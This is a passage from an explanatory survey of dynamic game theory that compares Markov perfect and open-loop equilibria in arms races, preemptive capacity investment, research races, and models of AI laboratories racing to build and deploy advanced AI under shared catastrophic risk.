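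One possible response is to allow only continuous rules, but Jaakkola and Wagener explain that this can leave a player with no best reply. At some stock level, a player may be indifferent between two very different plans, such as cleaning up the atmosphere and letting it get dirtier. It strictly prefers one plan just below that level and the other just above it, so its best reply jumps even if everyone else's rule is smooth. Another response, used in earlier work, is to allow jumps but forbid combinations of rules that cause problems. The strategies open to one player then depend on what the others are simultaneously choosing, which should not happen in a non-cooperative game.

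Fudenberg and Koh address this problem by defining which paths a pair of rules permits. At each point, firms may move at any speed the rules prescribe there or arbitrarily close by, or at an average of those speeds. In the example, a firm on the threshold may move at any speed from ½ to 1, so both paths are allowed. Each firm then values a pair of rules by the best path they permit, and it applies the same generous standard to any deviation it considers. The two firms might still count on different paths, so Fudenberg and Koh accept an outcome as an equilibrium only if a single path gives both firms their assigned payoffs.

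Jaakkola and Wagener use a related method, named after the mathematician Aleksei Filippov. Suppose a stock rises by 1 a year when it is just below some level and falls by 2 a year when it is just above, so that it gets stuck at that level. They treat the players as switching extremely quickly between the two kinds of behavior, spending two thirds of the time on the one that raises the stock and one third on the one that lowers it, and average their payoffs accordingly. Every combination of rules then has a payoff, and they prove that a player has exactly one Markov best reply to almost any set of rules the others might use. The rapid switching never happens in their equilibria.

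In Jaakkola and Wagener's method, altering a rule at a single point doesn't change payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh keep the speed prescribed exactly on the threshold, which matters because their pacing firms spend most of their time there. Jaakkola and Wagener's general results also cover only games with one stock, while Fudenberg and Koh have to track two capabilities and a safety threshold.

### Computing an equilibrium for two laboratories

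Another way to avoid these problems is to divide time into periods and limit the number of stocks and choices. *The Power Game*, a June 2026 draft that has not been peer reviewed, does this for two AI laboratories.

The state is the gap in capability between them. In each period, both labs choose how much to train, and the gap changes as follows:

next gap = (1 − μ) × current gap + lab 1's training − lab 2's training

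The imitation rate, μ, is the share of the lead that the lagging lab recovers each period by copying. Training uses computing power, which becomes more expensive as the labs leave less of it for serving customers. Some rewards go to whichever lab solves a problem first. The rest come from selling similar services, on which the better lab earns a margin and the other earns nothing. A lab that edges ahead starts to earn this margin, while a lab that falls slightly further behind has none to lose. Payoffs therefore have a kink where the labs are level, which is the main reason the draft does not rely on the smooth equations of continuous time.

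The calculation works backwards from the last period, when the labs have no future to consider and so play a one-off game at each possible gap. The modeller finds a Nash equilibrium of each game and records its value to each lab. In each earlier period, a lab's payoff is its immediate earnings plus the discounted value of the resulting gap, and the modeller again solves one game per gap. The draft does this for three periods, with 41 possible gaps and 7 levels of training, which makes 123 small games, each with 49 combinations of choices. The result is a Markov perfect equilibrium because each lab's strategy is a best reply at every gap in every period, including gaps the labs never reach.

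For a race with no last period, the draft uses a 1964 theorem to show that an equilibrium exists in which the labs' rules don't change over time, though the labs may have to choose at random between training levels.

A coarse grid of training amounts can make the labs appear to stop racing when they would otherwise keep training. When the labs are level, a very small amount of training is always worthwhile in this model, because its benefit is proportional to the amount while its cost grows with the square. Suppose the benefit is 0.1 per unit and the cost is half the square of the amount. Training 0.1 units then gains 0.01 and costs 0.005. But if the smallest nonzero amount on the grid is 0.25, training that much gains 0.025 and costs about 0.031, so neither lab trains at all.

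Shorter periods bring a computed equilibrium closer to one in continuous time. *On Discrete-Time Approximations to Infinite Horizon Differential Games* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on payoffs and strategies, no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating when all players use the discrete-time rules in the continuous game. The result assumes well-behaved strategies, so it may not hold for discontinuous rules.

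The method doesn't remove the problem of multiple equilibria either. Any of the 123 games may have more than one equilibrium, and the modeller's choice among them changes the values used in all earlier periods. *The Power Game* acknowledges this but doesn't settle how to choose. It presents its calculation as a check that the method works and doesn't fit the numbers to real labs. It also doesn't solve the same race for labs that commit in advance.

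## Why the two equilibria differ, and in which direction

The two solutions of the arms model use the same costs and payoffs. In both, a country invests until the marginal cost of a weapon equals its marginal value, λ. The results differ because λ has one more term when the rival can react.

### The strategic effect

Let R, B's reaction coefficient, be how much more B invests per year when A's stock is one unit larger. Let κ, the marginal value to A of B's stock, be how much one more unit of B's stock adds to A's discounted future payoff. If B's stock hurts A, κ is negative.

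While A holds the extra unit, B adds R more units a year than it otherwise would, and each of them changes A's future payoff by κ. The extra unit therefore brings A an additional κ × R per year, and the conditions for λ become

Open-loop: (r + δ) × λ = this year's benefit from one more unit + change in λ per year

Markov perfect: (r + δ) × λ = this year's benefit from one more unit + κ × R + change in λ per year

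The product κ × R is the strategic effect, the part of the return to investment that comes from changing the rival's later investment. It is missing from the open-loop condition because B's path is fixed, which makes R zero.

A follows a rule too, so a larger stock today changes A's own later investment. This adds no further term, because A is already investing the best amount at every point and a small change from that amount makes almost no difference to its payoff.

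*Weak and Strong Time Consistency in Differential Oligopoly Games with Capital Accumulation* (Cellini and Lambertini, 2005) gives the effect for any number of players as the sum of one such product for each rival. It also allows a rival's investment to affect A immediately, before it adds to the rival's stock. For example, if B's orders raise the price of chips, that cost to A must be added to κ before multiplying by R.

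The direction of the effect depends on the signs of κ and R. Suppose B's stock hurts A, so κ is negative. If B cuts back when A builds, their investments are strategic substitutes and R is also negative. The product κR is then positive, and A has more reason to invest than if B had committed. If B speeds up when A builds, their investments are strategic complements and R is positive. The product is then negative, and A has less reason to invest.

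Whether B speeds up or cuts back depends on B's payoff. In the arms model, another weapon is worth more to B when B is behind, so B builds more when A does. With factories, B often builds less when A builds more, because A's output lowers the price at which B can sell its own.

### The arms model, term by term

To calculate the strategic effect when the countries are level, A first needs κ. One more weapon for B costs A 0.2 of security this year. It also leads B to invest 0.1 less per year, since B now has a lead, and this partly makes up for the harm. Both r and δ are 0.1, so

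0.2 × κ = −0.2 − 0.1 × κ

which gives κ = −0.667. B's reaction coefficient is 0.1, so the strategic effect is −0.667 × 0.1 = −0.067. It reduces the yearly return on a weapon from 0.2 to 0.133. Dividing by r + δ gives a marginal value of 0.667 instead of 1, and each country invests accordingly.

The same result follows from how long a lead lasts. An extra weapon gives A a lead that shrinks by 10 percent a year through wear if B has committed, but by 20 percent a year if B reacts, because B then also builds to catch up. After five years, A keeps 61 percent of the lead in the first case and only 37 percent in the second, so the weapon is worth less to A when B reacts.

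The size of the effect depends mainly on θ₄, which sets how quickly further gains in the lead lose value. In these illustrative calculations, everything else stays the same:

| θ₄ | Reaction coefficient | Strategic effect | Investment if countries react | Investment if they commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | −0.023 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.67 | 1 |
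| 0.24 | 0.237 | −0.108 | 0.46 | 1 |

The difference is larger when countries are more patient, because they care more about the years in which the rival has caught up. If the discount rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and θ₄ stays at 0.06, committed countries invest 1.33 and reacting countries invest 0.78. Reacting countries then invest 41 percent less than committed ones, compared with 33 percent less at the higher rate.

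### Does monitoring reduce arms?

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that countries should be encouraged to monitor each other's weapons, because each would then disarm somewhat without a joint agreement. In the abstract of the version they published in 1990, they add that welfare is also higher.

The restraint comes from being watched. If A could watch B but B couldn't watch A, only B would have a reason to hold back.

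The conclusion also holds in at least one asymmetric case. Suppose A still wants a lead but B is content with parity, so that θ₃ is zero for B. The stocks then settle at 5.7 for A and 4.3 for B if both commit, and at 4.0 and 2.7 if both react. Both countries end up with fewer weapons and a higher yearly payoff when both react.

The Markov outcome is more sensitive to errors in observation. If B noticed only half of A's extra weapons, it would react half as strongly to each one A bought. The strategic effect would shrink from −0.067 to −0.033, and a weapon would be worth 0.83 to A. If each country always believed the other had 3.3 more weapons than it did, and both followed the Markov rule, each would invest 1 and their stocks would rise to 10, leaving them no better off than if they had committed in advance.

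The most important assumption is that payoffs are quadratic. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw use a quadratic formula as an approximation, which is exact only if preferences are quadratic and technology is linear. The formula implies that the further a country falls behind, the more it wants another weapon, even if it has no hope of catching up. But if weapons matter most when the two sides are close, a country that is far behind may give up. A would then gain from discouraging B, and the race could become more intense if the countries can observe each other.

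This seems at least as plausible for AI developers as the quadratic assumption. A developer slightly behind the leader may spend heavily to catch up, while one far behind may build products on someone else's model.

### Where the reactions come from

The idea that countries react to each other's weapons is much older than this model. Lewis Richardson, who began modeling arms races in 1919, assumed that each country builds faster when its rival has more weapons and slower when its own arsenal becomes a burden. With the numbers used here, the Markov rule produces an equation of the same form:

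change in A's stock per year = 0.667 + 0.1 × B's stock − 0.2 × A's stock

The countries in Richardson's models react automatically and, as Fearon points out, make no decisions. If their reactions are fixed habits, we can't use them to predict what would happen if weapons became cheaper or countries less ambitious.

Game theorists tried to derive the reactions from choices. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* shows that when costs are quadratic and each country responds to current stocks, the equilibrium has the same structure as Richardson's model. His coefficients can then be calculated from the countries' costs and aims. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw credit Simaan and Cruz's *Formulation of Richardson's Model of Arms Race from a Differential Game Viewpoint* (1975) with an equilibrium of this kind, in which nations can monitor each other's stocks. An earlier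 study by Brito let countries choose but assumed that they commit in advance. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw add an economic account of the choice between weapons and consumption, and they compare committing with reacting.

### When states can use their weapons

In all these models, countries accumulate weapons but never fight. In Fearon's model, by contrast, each of two states decides in every period whether to build one unit of arms, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack. Arms never wear out, and an attack succeeds if the ratio of the attacker's arms to the defender's is high enough.

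Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as the defender to win. If both states have 2 units, either could build a third while the other stood still, and then attack and win. At 3 units each, one more gives a ratio of only 4 to 3, which is not enough. In the Markov perfect equilibrium, the states therefore build up to 3 units each and stop. They stop at 1 unit each if an attacker needs three times as many arms, and at 11 each if it needs only 1.1 times as many.

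Better monitoring also reduces arms in Fearon's model, but there it does so by making a surprise attack harder to prepare. In the arms model, countries buy less because the rival's response makes weapons less useful. The number of weapons states need in Fearon's model depends on how much a state can build before its rival notices. If detection took twice as long and a state could build 2 units in that time, the states in the example would have to reach 6 units each before it was safe to stop.

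The ability to react also makes it safe to stop. If both states had committed to stop at 3 units, A could break its commitment, build 2 more and win a war. Fearon does not solve an open-loop version of the model, so his paper does not directly compare the two equilibria.

Fearon's formulas show how much a reaction can vary within one equilibrium. The table applies them to a case in which B has 3 units of arms and an attacker needs 1.5 times as many as its target to conquer it. Building costs half a state's income for the period, conquest raises the winner's income by 80 percent, and each period counts 10 percent less than the one before.

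| A's stock | Chance that B builds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | Neither state can win by building once more |
| 4 | 93% | One more unit would allow A to attack and win |
| 5 | 7% | A can already win, and B is safe only if it builds and A doesn't |
| 6 | 0% | A can win even if B builds |

B responds strongly when A moves from 3 units to 4, but almost gives up when A moves from 4 to 5. A single coefficient of 0.1 cannot describe a reaction that changes from positive to negative.

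The percentages between 0 and 100 arise because each state would do worse if the other could predict its choice. When A has 4 units and B has 3, A would like to build if it expected B to stand still, but B would build if it expected A to build. Fearon suggests reading the percentages as uncertainty about leaders' private preferences, since he does not think leaders choose at random.

When the states want different things, this uncertainty can affect the race from the start. Fearon considers one state that wants territory and another that wants only to be safe. In his examples, there is at least a 97 percent chance that only the second state arms and the race ends peacefully. In one of them, though, if both states build one unit and the race continues, the risk of war from that point is 46 percent.

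Fearon's results also cast doubt on the agreement described earlier, in which two countries stop buying weapons and threaten to resume if either cheats. A country that has lost a war can't carry out such a threat. In his model, no agreement can hold arms below the first safe level, though agreements on monitoring could lower that level.

### When the two equilibria coincide

The strategic effect disappears if either κ or R is zero. If κ is zero because nothing B does affects A, there is no race to study. In the more interesting cases, B's stock affects A but B does not react to A's stock.

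Knowing when the two equilibria coincide is useful because the simpler open-loop equilibrium is then also subgame perfect. But Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel (2013), in *Open and Closed Loop Nash Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Players*, warns that mixing the methods for the two equilibria can give false results in games where they differ.

In the arms model, the two equilibria coincide when θ₄ is zero, because another weapon is then worth the same to B whatever the gap. B's weapons still hurt A, and by more than before, with κ at −1 rather than −0.667, because B no longer slows down once it has a lead. But R is zero, so both countries invest 1 in either equilibrium.

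In other games, the rival's stock is irrelevant to a player's decision. *A Class of Differential Games Where the Closed-Loop and Open-Loop Nash Equilibria Coincide* (Reinganum, 1980) identifies games with an equilibrium in which players' actions depend only on the date, even though they could respond to the stocks. The research race described earlier, in which success today depends only on today's effort, shows how this can happen. Past effort affects the chance that a lab has already won. If neither has, their prize and costs don't depend on how hard they worked before, so neither has a reason to respond to the stocks.

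It can be hard to recognise when the two equilibria differ. Cellini and Lambertini study firms that build capacity and always use all of it. Each firm invests in proportion to λ, the marginal value of its own capacity. The rival's capacity doesn't appear in this rule, but firms still react to it because it affects the price at which they will sell, and therefore λ. The equilibria therefore differ. According to the abstract of *Differential Oligopoly Games where the Closed-Loop Memoryless and Open-Loop Equilibria Coincide*, however, they coincide in a game with the same rule for accumulating capital.

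Cellini and Lambertini argue that the equilibria do coincide in a second game, in which a firm builds up capital by holding back some of its output from sale. The price depends on how much firms sell and not directly on how much capital they own. But a similar problem may remain, because a firm with a lot of capital has more to sell in later years, and a rival that foresees this might change its own sales. A safer test is to solve for the Markov equilibrium and check whether investment is the same at different capital stocks.

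### Many small players

Reactions may also become negligible when there are many players. Suppose a developer has 100 small rivals. Each additional unit held by a rival lowers the developer's payoff by 0.01, and each rival invests 0.01 more when the developer adds a unit. The strategic effect is 100 × (−0.01) × 0.01 = −0.01, which is small enough to ignore in most models.

But this works only if each reaction is small. If all 100 rivals watch this developer and each invests 0.1 more, the total effect is −0.1, which is larger in magnitude than the effect in the two-country arms model. Fudenberg and Levine study when small players can be ignored in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players* (1988). Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel describes their counterexample, in which the two kinds of equilibrium differ even with infinitely many players because everyone can observe what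 each individual did.

Her own theorem shows that the equilibria are equivalent in a large class of games with infinitely many players. In these games, players respond to their own stock and to a common one, such as the state of an ecosystem, which no individual can noticeably affect. Imperfect observation can have a similar effect. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* considers one large player facing many small ones whose individual actions others can observe. If those observations are noisy and the large player controls a limited number of actions, the equilibria approach those of a game with infinitely many small players.

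A race among a few leading AI developers doesn't fit these conditions. Each developer is large enough to affect the others and follows each rival's releases and data-centre projects. The result may apply better to the thousands of firms that build products on these developers' models.

### The sign rule and its limits

The table shows how A's incentive to invest changes when B can react, compared with a case in which B has committed.

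| | B invests more when A's stock rises | B invests less when A's stock rises |
|---|---|---|
| B's stock hurts A | Weaker incentive, as in the arms model | Stronger incentive, as with firms that compete for a market by building capacity |
| B's stock helps A | Stronger incentive | Weaker incentive, as when A expects B to do less safety research if A does more |

The rule applies at particular stocks and for particular strategies. B's reaction can change sign as the race goes on, as it does in Fearon's model, and so can κ. In the quadratic arms model, when A's lead exceeds 6.67, A would be better off if B had more weapons. This implausible result is a flaw in the formula.

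The rule also doesn't rank every Markov equilibrium against the open-loop one. Players react differently in different Markov equilibria, so a sign calculated for one may not hold for another. When the players are unequal, a change in one player's incentive also changes the stocks the other responds to, so the incentives at one point don't determine where both players end up.

A weaker incentive to invest can be good or bad for the players. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* shows that, for certain games, players who react by linear rules behave like committed players with a different discount rate. The arms model works this way when the countries are level. Reacting countries with a discount rate of 0.1 invest 0.667, exactly what committed countries would invest with a rate of 0.2. Acting as if they were less patient saves both countries money. But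 when players share a resource they can use up, committed players conserve more. A player that leaves some of the resource for later must expect a reacting rival to take part of it.

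## Over-investment meant to hold a rival back

A firm that expects its rival to cut back when it expands has a reason to build more than it could otherwise justify. Economists call this preemptive investment, and their usual example is a factory. The argument for it has four premises:

- The factory lasts, so it will still be there when the rival makes its own decision.
- The rival sees the factory before deciding.
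- The rival then builds less than it would have built.
- The firm gains more from the rival's restraint than it loses on the extra capacity.

If any of these conditions does not hold, the extra capacity is a waste of money. Spending on AI may meet them in some cases but not in others.

### Building before the rival decides

The early models had one established firm and one possible newcomer. In a 1979 working paper that became *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Dixit studied how the established firm can use its decisions before entry to influence what the newcomer expects to happen afterwards.

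Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the total amount sold. A unit of capacity costs 30, and using it costs nothing. If an established firm and a newcomer choose their capacity at the same time, each builds 23.3 units and earns 544. If the established firm builds first, it does best by building 35 units. The newcomer then faces a lower price and builds only 17.5. The established firm earns about 613 and the newcomer 306.

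The established firm can earn even more if the newcomer has to pay a fixed cost of 200 to enter. With 42 units already in place, the newcomer could earn at most 196 before paying that cost, so it stays out and the established firm earns 1,176 as the only seller.

This works only if the newcomer believes that the established firm would use its capacity. With 42 units it would, because even the last unit adds a little revenue after entry. If entering costs only 100, the established firm would have to sell 50 units to make entry unprofitable, but once the newcomer had arrived, it would rather sell 43.3 and leave the rest idle. The newcomer foresees this and enters. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from AUEB, a university in Athens, Dixit corrected an earlier paper by Michael Spence on this point. Spence had argued that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry, but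 his equilibrium was not subgame perfect.

In these models, firms choose their capital only once. In *Competition in Tangible Variables*, a chapter of their book on dynamic oligopoly, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole call it very restrictive to assume that an established firm can't invest again after a newcomer arrives.

In *Investment Strategy and Growth in a New Market* (1979), Spence models firms that face physical and financial limits on how fast they can build up capital. A firm that enters early or grows quickly can build extra capacity before its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Tirole developed this model in *Capital as a Commitment* (1983) and found that it also has equilibria in which both firms stop building early. Each firm stops because it expects that if it kept building, its rival would start again.

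Novy-Marx points out that demand in these models never grows and capital never wears out, so the race eventually ends. The leader builds past the point where it would stop if its rival's capacity were fixed, and the follower stays permanently smaller.

In Reynolds's 1987 model, two firms keep investing forever, and both settle at a higher capacity when they can react to each other than when they commit to their plans in advance. This happens even if neither firm has a head start.

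### Two meanings of commitment

Firms have a reason to preempt each other in a Markov perfect equilibrium, where they can't commit to any plan, but not in an open-loop equilibrium, where they commit to everything they will ever build. This may seem odd, because economists often describe a factory as a commitment.

Open-loop firms commit at the same moment, so neither has a later decision that the other can influence. A Markov firm can't promise to build anything next year, but whatever it builds this year will still be there when its rival decides what to do next year. Its spending this year is therefore a commitment made before the rival's next choice.

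Maskin and Tirole make the same point from the rival's side. Reacting to a firm's move makes sense only if the firm will still be stuck with that move when the reaction takes effect, for example because it has installed machines that it could sell only for scrap.

The established firm in the example above gains because only it builds first. In Reynolds's model, each firm keeps building before the other's next decision, so both try to hold their rival back.

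### What two equal firms pay for influence

A small capacity game shows the cost. Two firms sell the same product, and each earns this much per year:

(100 − own capacity − rival's capacity) × own capacity − ½ × investment²

Capacity wears out at 10 percent a year, and both firms discount the future at 10 percent. These numbers are again only illustrative.

If the firms commit, one more unit of capacity adds 100 − 2 × own capacity − rival's capacity to a firm's yearly profit. When both have settled at the same capacity x, this is 100 − 3x. Each firm then invests 0.1x a year to replace what wears out, and that is also the marginal cost of investment. The open-loop condition from earlier becomes

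0.2 × 0.1x = 100 − 3x

so each firm settles at 33.1 units. If the firms chose together, they would also count the revenue that each unit takes from the other firm. The right-hand side would be 100 − 4x, and each firm would have 24.9.

For firms that react, a quadratic value function works here as it did in the arms model, except that the rule depends on both capacities and not just on the gap between them. Matching coefficients gives

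investment = 60.4 − 1.16 × own capacity − 0.39 × rival's capacity

The reaction coefficient is therefore −0.39.

| Illustrative long-run result | Joint control | Open-loop | Markov perfect, linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of each firm | 24.9 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| Price | 50.2 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Yearly profit of each firm | 1,247 | 1,113 | 975 |

If the market were twice as large, with 200 in place of 100, the capacities would double and the profits would quadruple.

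In the Markov equilibrium, the firm's last unit of capacity directly reduces its yearly profit by 9.8, because it lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. The firm builds the unit only because doing so leads the rival to invest 0.39 less a year. Each additional unit of rival capacity would cost the firm 26.9 in discounted profit, so this reduction is worth 26.9 × 0.39 = 10.5 a year. The remaining 0.7 just covers the yearly cost of holding the unit.

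Both firms reason this way, so each faces a rival with 10 percent more capacity than if both had committed, and earns 12 percent less. The result is almost the same if both start with no capacity and we count profits from the first day. But a firm that alone gave up preempting would earn even less, because its rival would expand in response.

The influence also fades quickly. If one firm begins a year with one more unit of capacity than usual, it has only 0.31 of that unit left at the end of the year, and its rival is 0.11 below its usual capacity. To keep holding its rival back, each firm has to maintain capacity that it would rather not own.

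Customers gain because they pay 26.8 instead of 33.8, so over-investment hurts the firms but not necessarily society. Society could lose if the extra capacity endangered other people, but this game does not include that risk.

### Capital that firms can sell

Investment can preempt a rival even if the investor could later reverse it, for example by selling a factory. *Dynamic oligopoly with capacity adjustment costs* (Reynolds, 1991) shows this in a model where firms can reduce their capacity as well as increase it, but changing it is costly. The firms still invest to preempt their rivals.

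The capacity game above is also of this kind, since a firm can shed capacity at the same cost as it adds it. At the original adjustment cost, firms that react end up with 10 percent more capacity than firms that commit. The difference would fall to 2 percent if adjustment cost 100 times as much, and it rises to about 11 percent as the cost approaches zero. Cheaper adjustment makes each unit of capacity a weaker commitment, but it also lets the rival respond faster. Past capacity would stop mattering only if firms could change their capacity instantly and for free.

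Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), in *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*, find that reversible capital can even encourage preemption. In their model, two firms add or remove capacity in large blocks, and neither knows exactly what a block would cost the other. They keep building as long as they are about the same size. Once one is clearly ahead, they stop building and start to remove some of the excess, beginning with the smaller firm. If they couldn't remove it, both would expect years of low prices after a race and might never start one.

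Besanko and colleagues suggest that this could explain why North American newsprint producers, who can convert their machines to make other kinds of paper, seem to have raced to add capacity, while British brickmakers, who can't easily shut down a kiln and restart it, seem to have avoided such races. Two industries are little evidence for a general rule. The model also has several equilibria for some parameter values, so the outcome also depends on what firms expect of each other.

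### Rivals who can't see or won't yield

A firm that wants to hold a rival back has to make its investment visible. In the capacity game, a firm that secretly built one unit too many would lose 9.8 a year and gain nothing, because its rival would carry on as before.

DuPont is a well-known example. In the early 1970s it had 40 percent of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and it began building a plant twice the normal size to discourage its rivals from expanding. Besanko and colleagues cite studies that attribute its later dominance to this strategy.

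But publicity can also have the opposite effect. In the North American paper and pulp industry, according to research they cite, a firm that had announced a project was more likely to complete it if a rival announced one too. Another study, of 24 chemical industries, found that preemption might be only temporary and that it mainly helped firms take turns investing and avoid building too much at once.

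A rival's best response to over-investment may be to expand too. Novy-Marx shows that this depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose two firms are the same size and one adds a unit of capacity. If a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 2 percent, the other firm's best response is to build 0.2 units less. If the same fall raises sales by only two thirds of a percent, its best response is to build 0.33 units *more*. When a rival grows, a firm's share of the market shrinks, so it has less to lose from pushing the price down further. If customers respond weakly to price, this outweighs the drop in price that the rival's growth has already caused.

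Novy-Marx objects more broadly to the idea that a leader can keep its rival small forever. If demand grows or capital wears out, new opportunities to invest will keep arising. A follower that gave way now would have to give way again later. It therefore uses its own capital as a commitment against the leader, investing earlier than it otherwise would to stop the leader from taking the next opportunity. It can do this because it produces less than the leader and so loses less when the price falls.

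This is consistent with the capacity game, where neither firm keeps a lead either and the attempt to gain one leaves both worse off. It does suggest that the lasting advantage in the models by Spence and Dixit comes from a static market. Novy-Marx accepts that an early lead can be valuable for other reasons, for instance if a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

### Preemption when demand is uncertain

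In the models so far, firms know what demand will be. If they don't, and they can't undo an investment, waiting has what economists call an option value, because a firm that waits can still invest later and avoids the risk of building more than it needs if demand falls.

In Steven Grenadier's (2002) open-loop model with random demand, mentioned earlier, firms keep part of this value even though they compete. Suppose that firms just break even if they invest whenever the price reaches 10, and that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 2 percent. Novy-Marx's formulas then imply that a monopolist would wait for a price of 20, while two equal firms that had committed in advance would wait for 13.3.

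Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected in 2009 that this equilibrium is not subgame perfect. If a firm sees that its rival is waiting for 13.3, it can invest a little earlier and take the opportunity for itself. The rival can then move earlier still, and so on down to 10, where nobody expects to profit from new capacity. Two firms would then invest as if in a perfectly competitive market. Back and Paulsen also argued that it is very hard to define strategies that respond to actual investment in such a model.

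Steg (2024) finds in *Strategic Irreversible Investment* that the outcome depends on how firms react. If both firms invest whenever the price rises above some constant level, that level is 10 in the only Markov perfect equilibrium, and new investment earns nothing. Steg calls this the "preemption trap".

Firms can escape it by using a rule that depends on their sizes:

price at which firms invest = 10 + c ÷ capital of the larger firm

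The number c can range from zero to a limit set by the firms' initial capital. If each firm starts with 10 units, the limit is 33.3, and at that limit they first invest when the price reaches 13.3. If one firm then grew to 20 units on its own, the price at which both invest would fall to 11.7. The smaller firm would start investing at lower prices and catch up, and future prices would be lower for both. A firm that foresees this has no reason to build more than planned.

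This threat, like the one in the climate game, does not require firms to remember past moves. But a firm's rival responds in two ways, and, as in Fearon's model, a single coefficient can't describe both. The rival invests instead if the firm waits too long, as in the usual account of preemption, and becomes more aggressive later if the firm builds too much.

Steg's result limits preemption but does not eliminate it. Even with the highest possible c, the firms first invest at the open-loop price of 13.3 and then at ever lower prices as they grow, so they still wait less than firms that have committed to their investment plans.

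In one of the Markov equilibria that Novy-Marx finds, the firms invest exactly as they would if they had committed to their investment plans in advance. The equilibrium in which they share monopoly profits holds because each firm would immediately match any expansion by the other. It breaks down if firms observe each other's capacity with even a tiny error, because each would sometimes mistakenly believe that the other had pulled ahead and build to catch up, and the other would then build more too.

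Steg considers the preemption trap less reasonable than the more profitable equilibria because firms in the trap invest even though they gain nothing by it. This argument is about which equilibrium sensible firms would choose, so it does not show that real firms avoid the trap.

### Leaders and laggards in a research race

A research race ends when someone makes the discovery, so each lab's effort depends on how far it and its rival are from making it. We can see this by extending the earlier example of two labs competing for a prize worth 1. The cost and effect of effort are the same as before, but there is no deadline, a lab may need several successes to win, and each lab can see how many the other still needs.

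| Steps left for leader and follower | Leader's intensity | Follower's intensity | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 6% |

The labs work hardest when they are level. A lab that falls one step behind cuts its effort by more than half, because it now needs two successes before its rival has one. The leader also slows down. Because the labs don't discount the future, its only reason to hurry is the chance that the follower catches up. A leader that did discount the future would slow down less.

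Completing a step therefore benefits a lab beyond the progress itself, because it also discourages the other lab. When both labs have two steps left, each works at an intensity of 0.36. If one completes a step, the other lowers its intensity to 0.25.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers found the same pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

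If progress involves no luck, the follower may give up. Suppose both labs can advance at the same top speed and one is slightly ahead. Whatever the follower does, the leader can respond and still finish first, so the follower would lose everything it spent. It therefore drops out, and the leader can then slow to the pace it would choose alone. Harris and Vickers studied races of this kind in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). Fudenberg, Tirole and two co-authors had shown in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) how a very small lead can be enough to make the follower drop out.

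In their paper, a laggard stays in the race only if it has some chance of overtaking the leader, either because discoveries depend partly on luck or because the leader learns of the laggard's progress only after a delay. Secrecy, which makes a preemptive factory useless, can therefore make a research race more intense.

A laggard can also work harder than the leader. In Ulrich Doraszelski's *An R&D Race with Knowledge Accumulation* (2003), a firm's existing knowledge keeps improving its chance of success, even if it does little research today. A firm that knows a lot can therefore do less research, while one that knows less may gain more from additional research and, in some versions of the model, works harder to catch up.

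When laggards try harder, an early lead provokes more competition, as in the arms model, and preemption loses its point.

### Racing to deploy first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies preemption to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Two countries or firms can deploy such a system, and the first to do so takes most or all of its value. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

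Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each side 100. If V is the value of safe AGI and the winner takes all of it, the expected payoffs are

Side that deploys: 0.8V − 20 − 10

Other side: −20

Deploying is better than being second when V is above 12.5. The expected loss from the catastrophe, 20, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the side that deploys has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 37.5. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each side would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both expect to be worse off than if nobody deployed.

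If the loss from the catastrophe were 200 instead of 100, each side would still prefer to go first at any value above 12.5, but deployment would have a positive expected payoff only above 62.5. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither side and widens the range of values at which each prefers to go first even though deployment has a negative expected payoff.

The argument depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do. At a value of 20, the side that deploys gets −14 and the other gets −20, but if neither deploys, both get zero. A side that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the risk is large enough, but replies that the model describes the situation before a race begins. Tan assumes that once the race is under way, each side takes it for granted that the other will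 go ahead. That may be realistic, but it does not follow from the payoffs.

Beliefs about safety can make over-investment worse. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it will believe that deploying first lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With these numbers, it would be willing to deploy a system that had no value to keep the rival from going first. Each side can believe that its own system is safer, though they can't both be right.

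Tan considers two remedies, either of which would, in this example, remove the incentive to deploy before it is worthwhile for the two sides together. The first guarantees the other side 40 percent of the prize, and the second makes whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 200, twice one side's loss from the catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global disaster, and sees liability as more useful for accidents that society would survive.

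Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A leader that can confirm its rival is years behind has time to work on safety, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Laggards in patent races give up at this point because stopping saves them money, but in Tan's model, staying out of the race doesn't protect the loser from a catastrophe.

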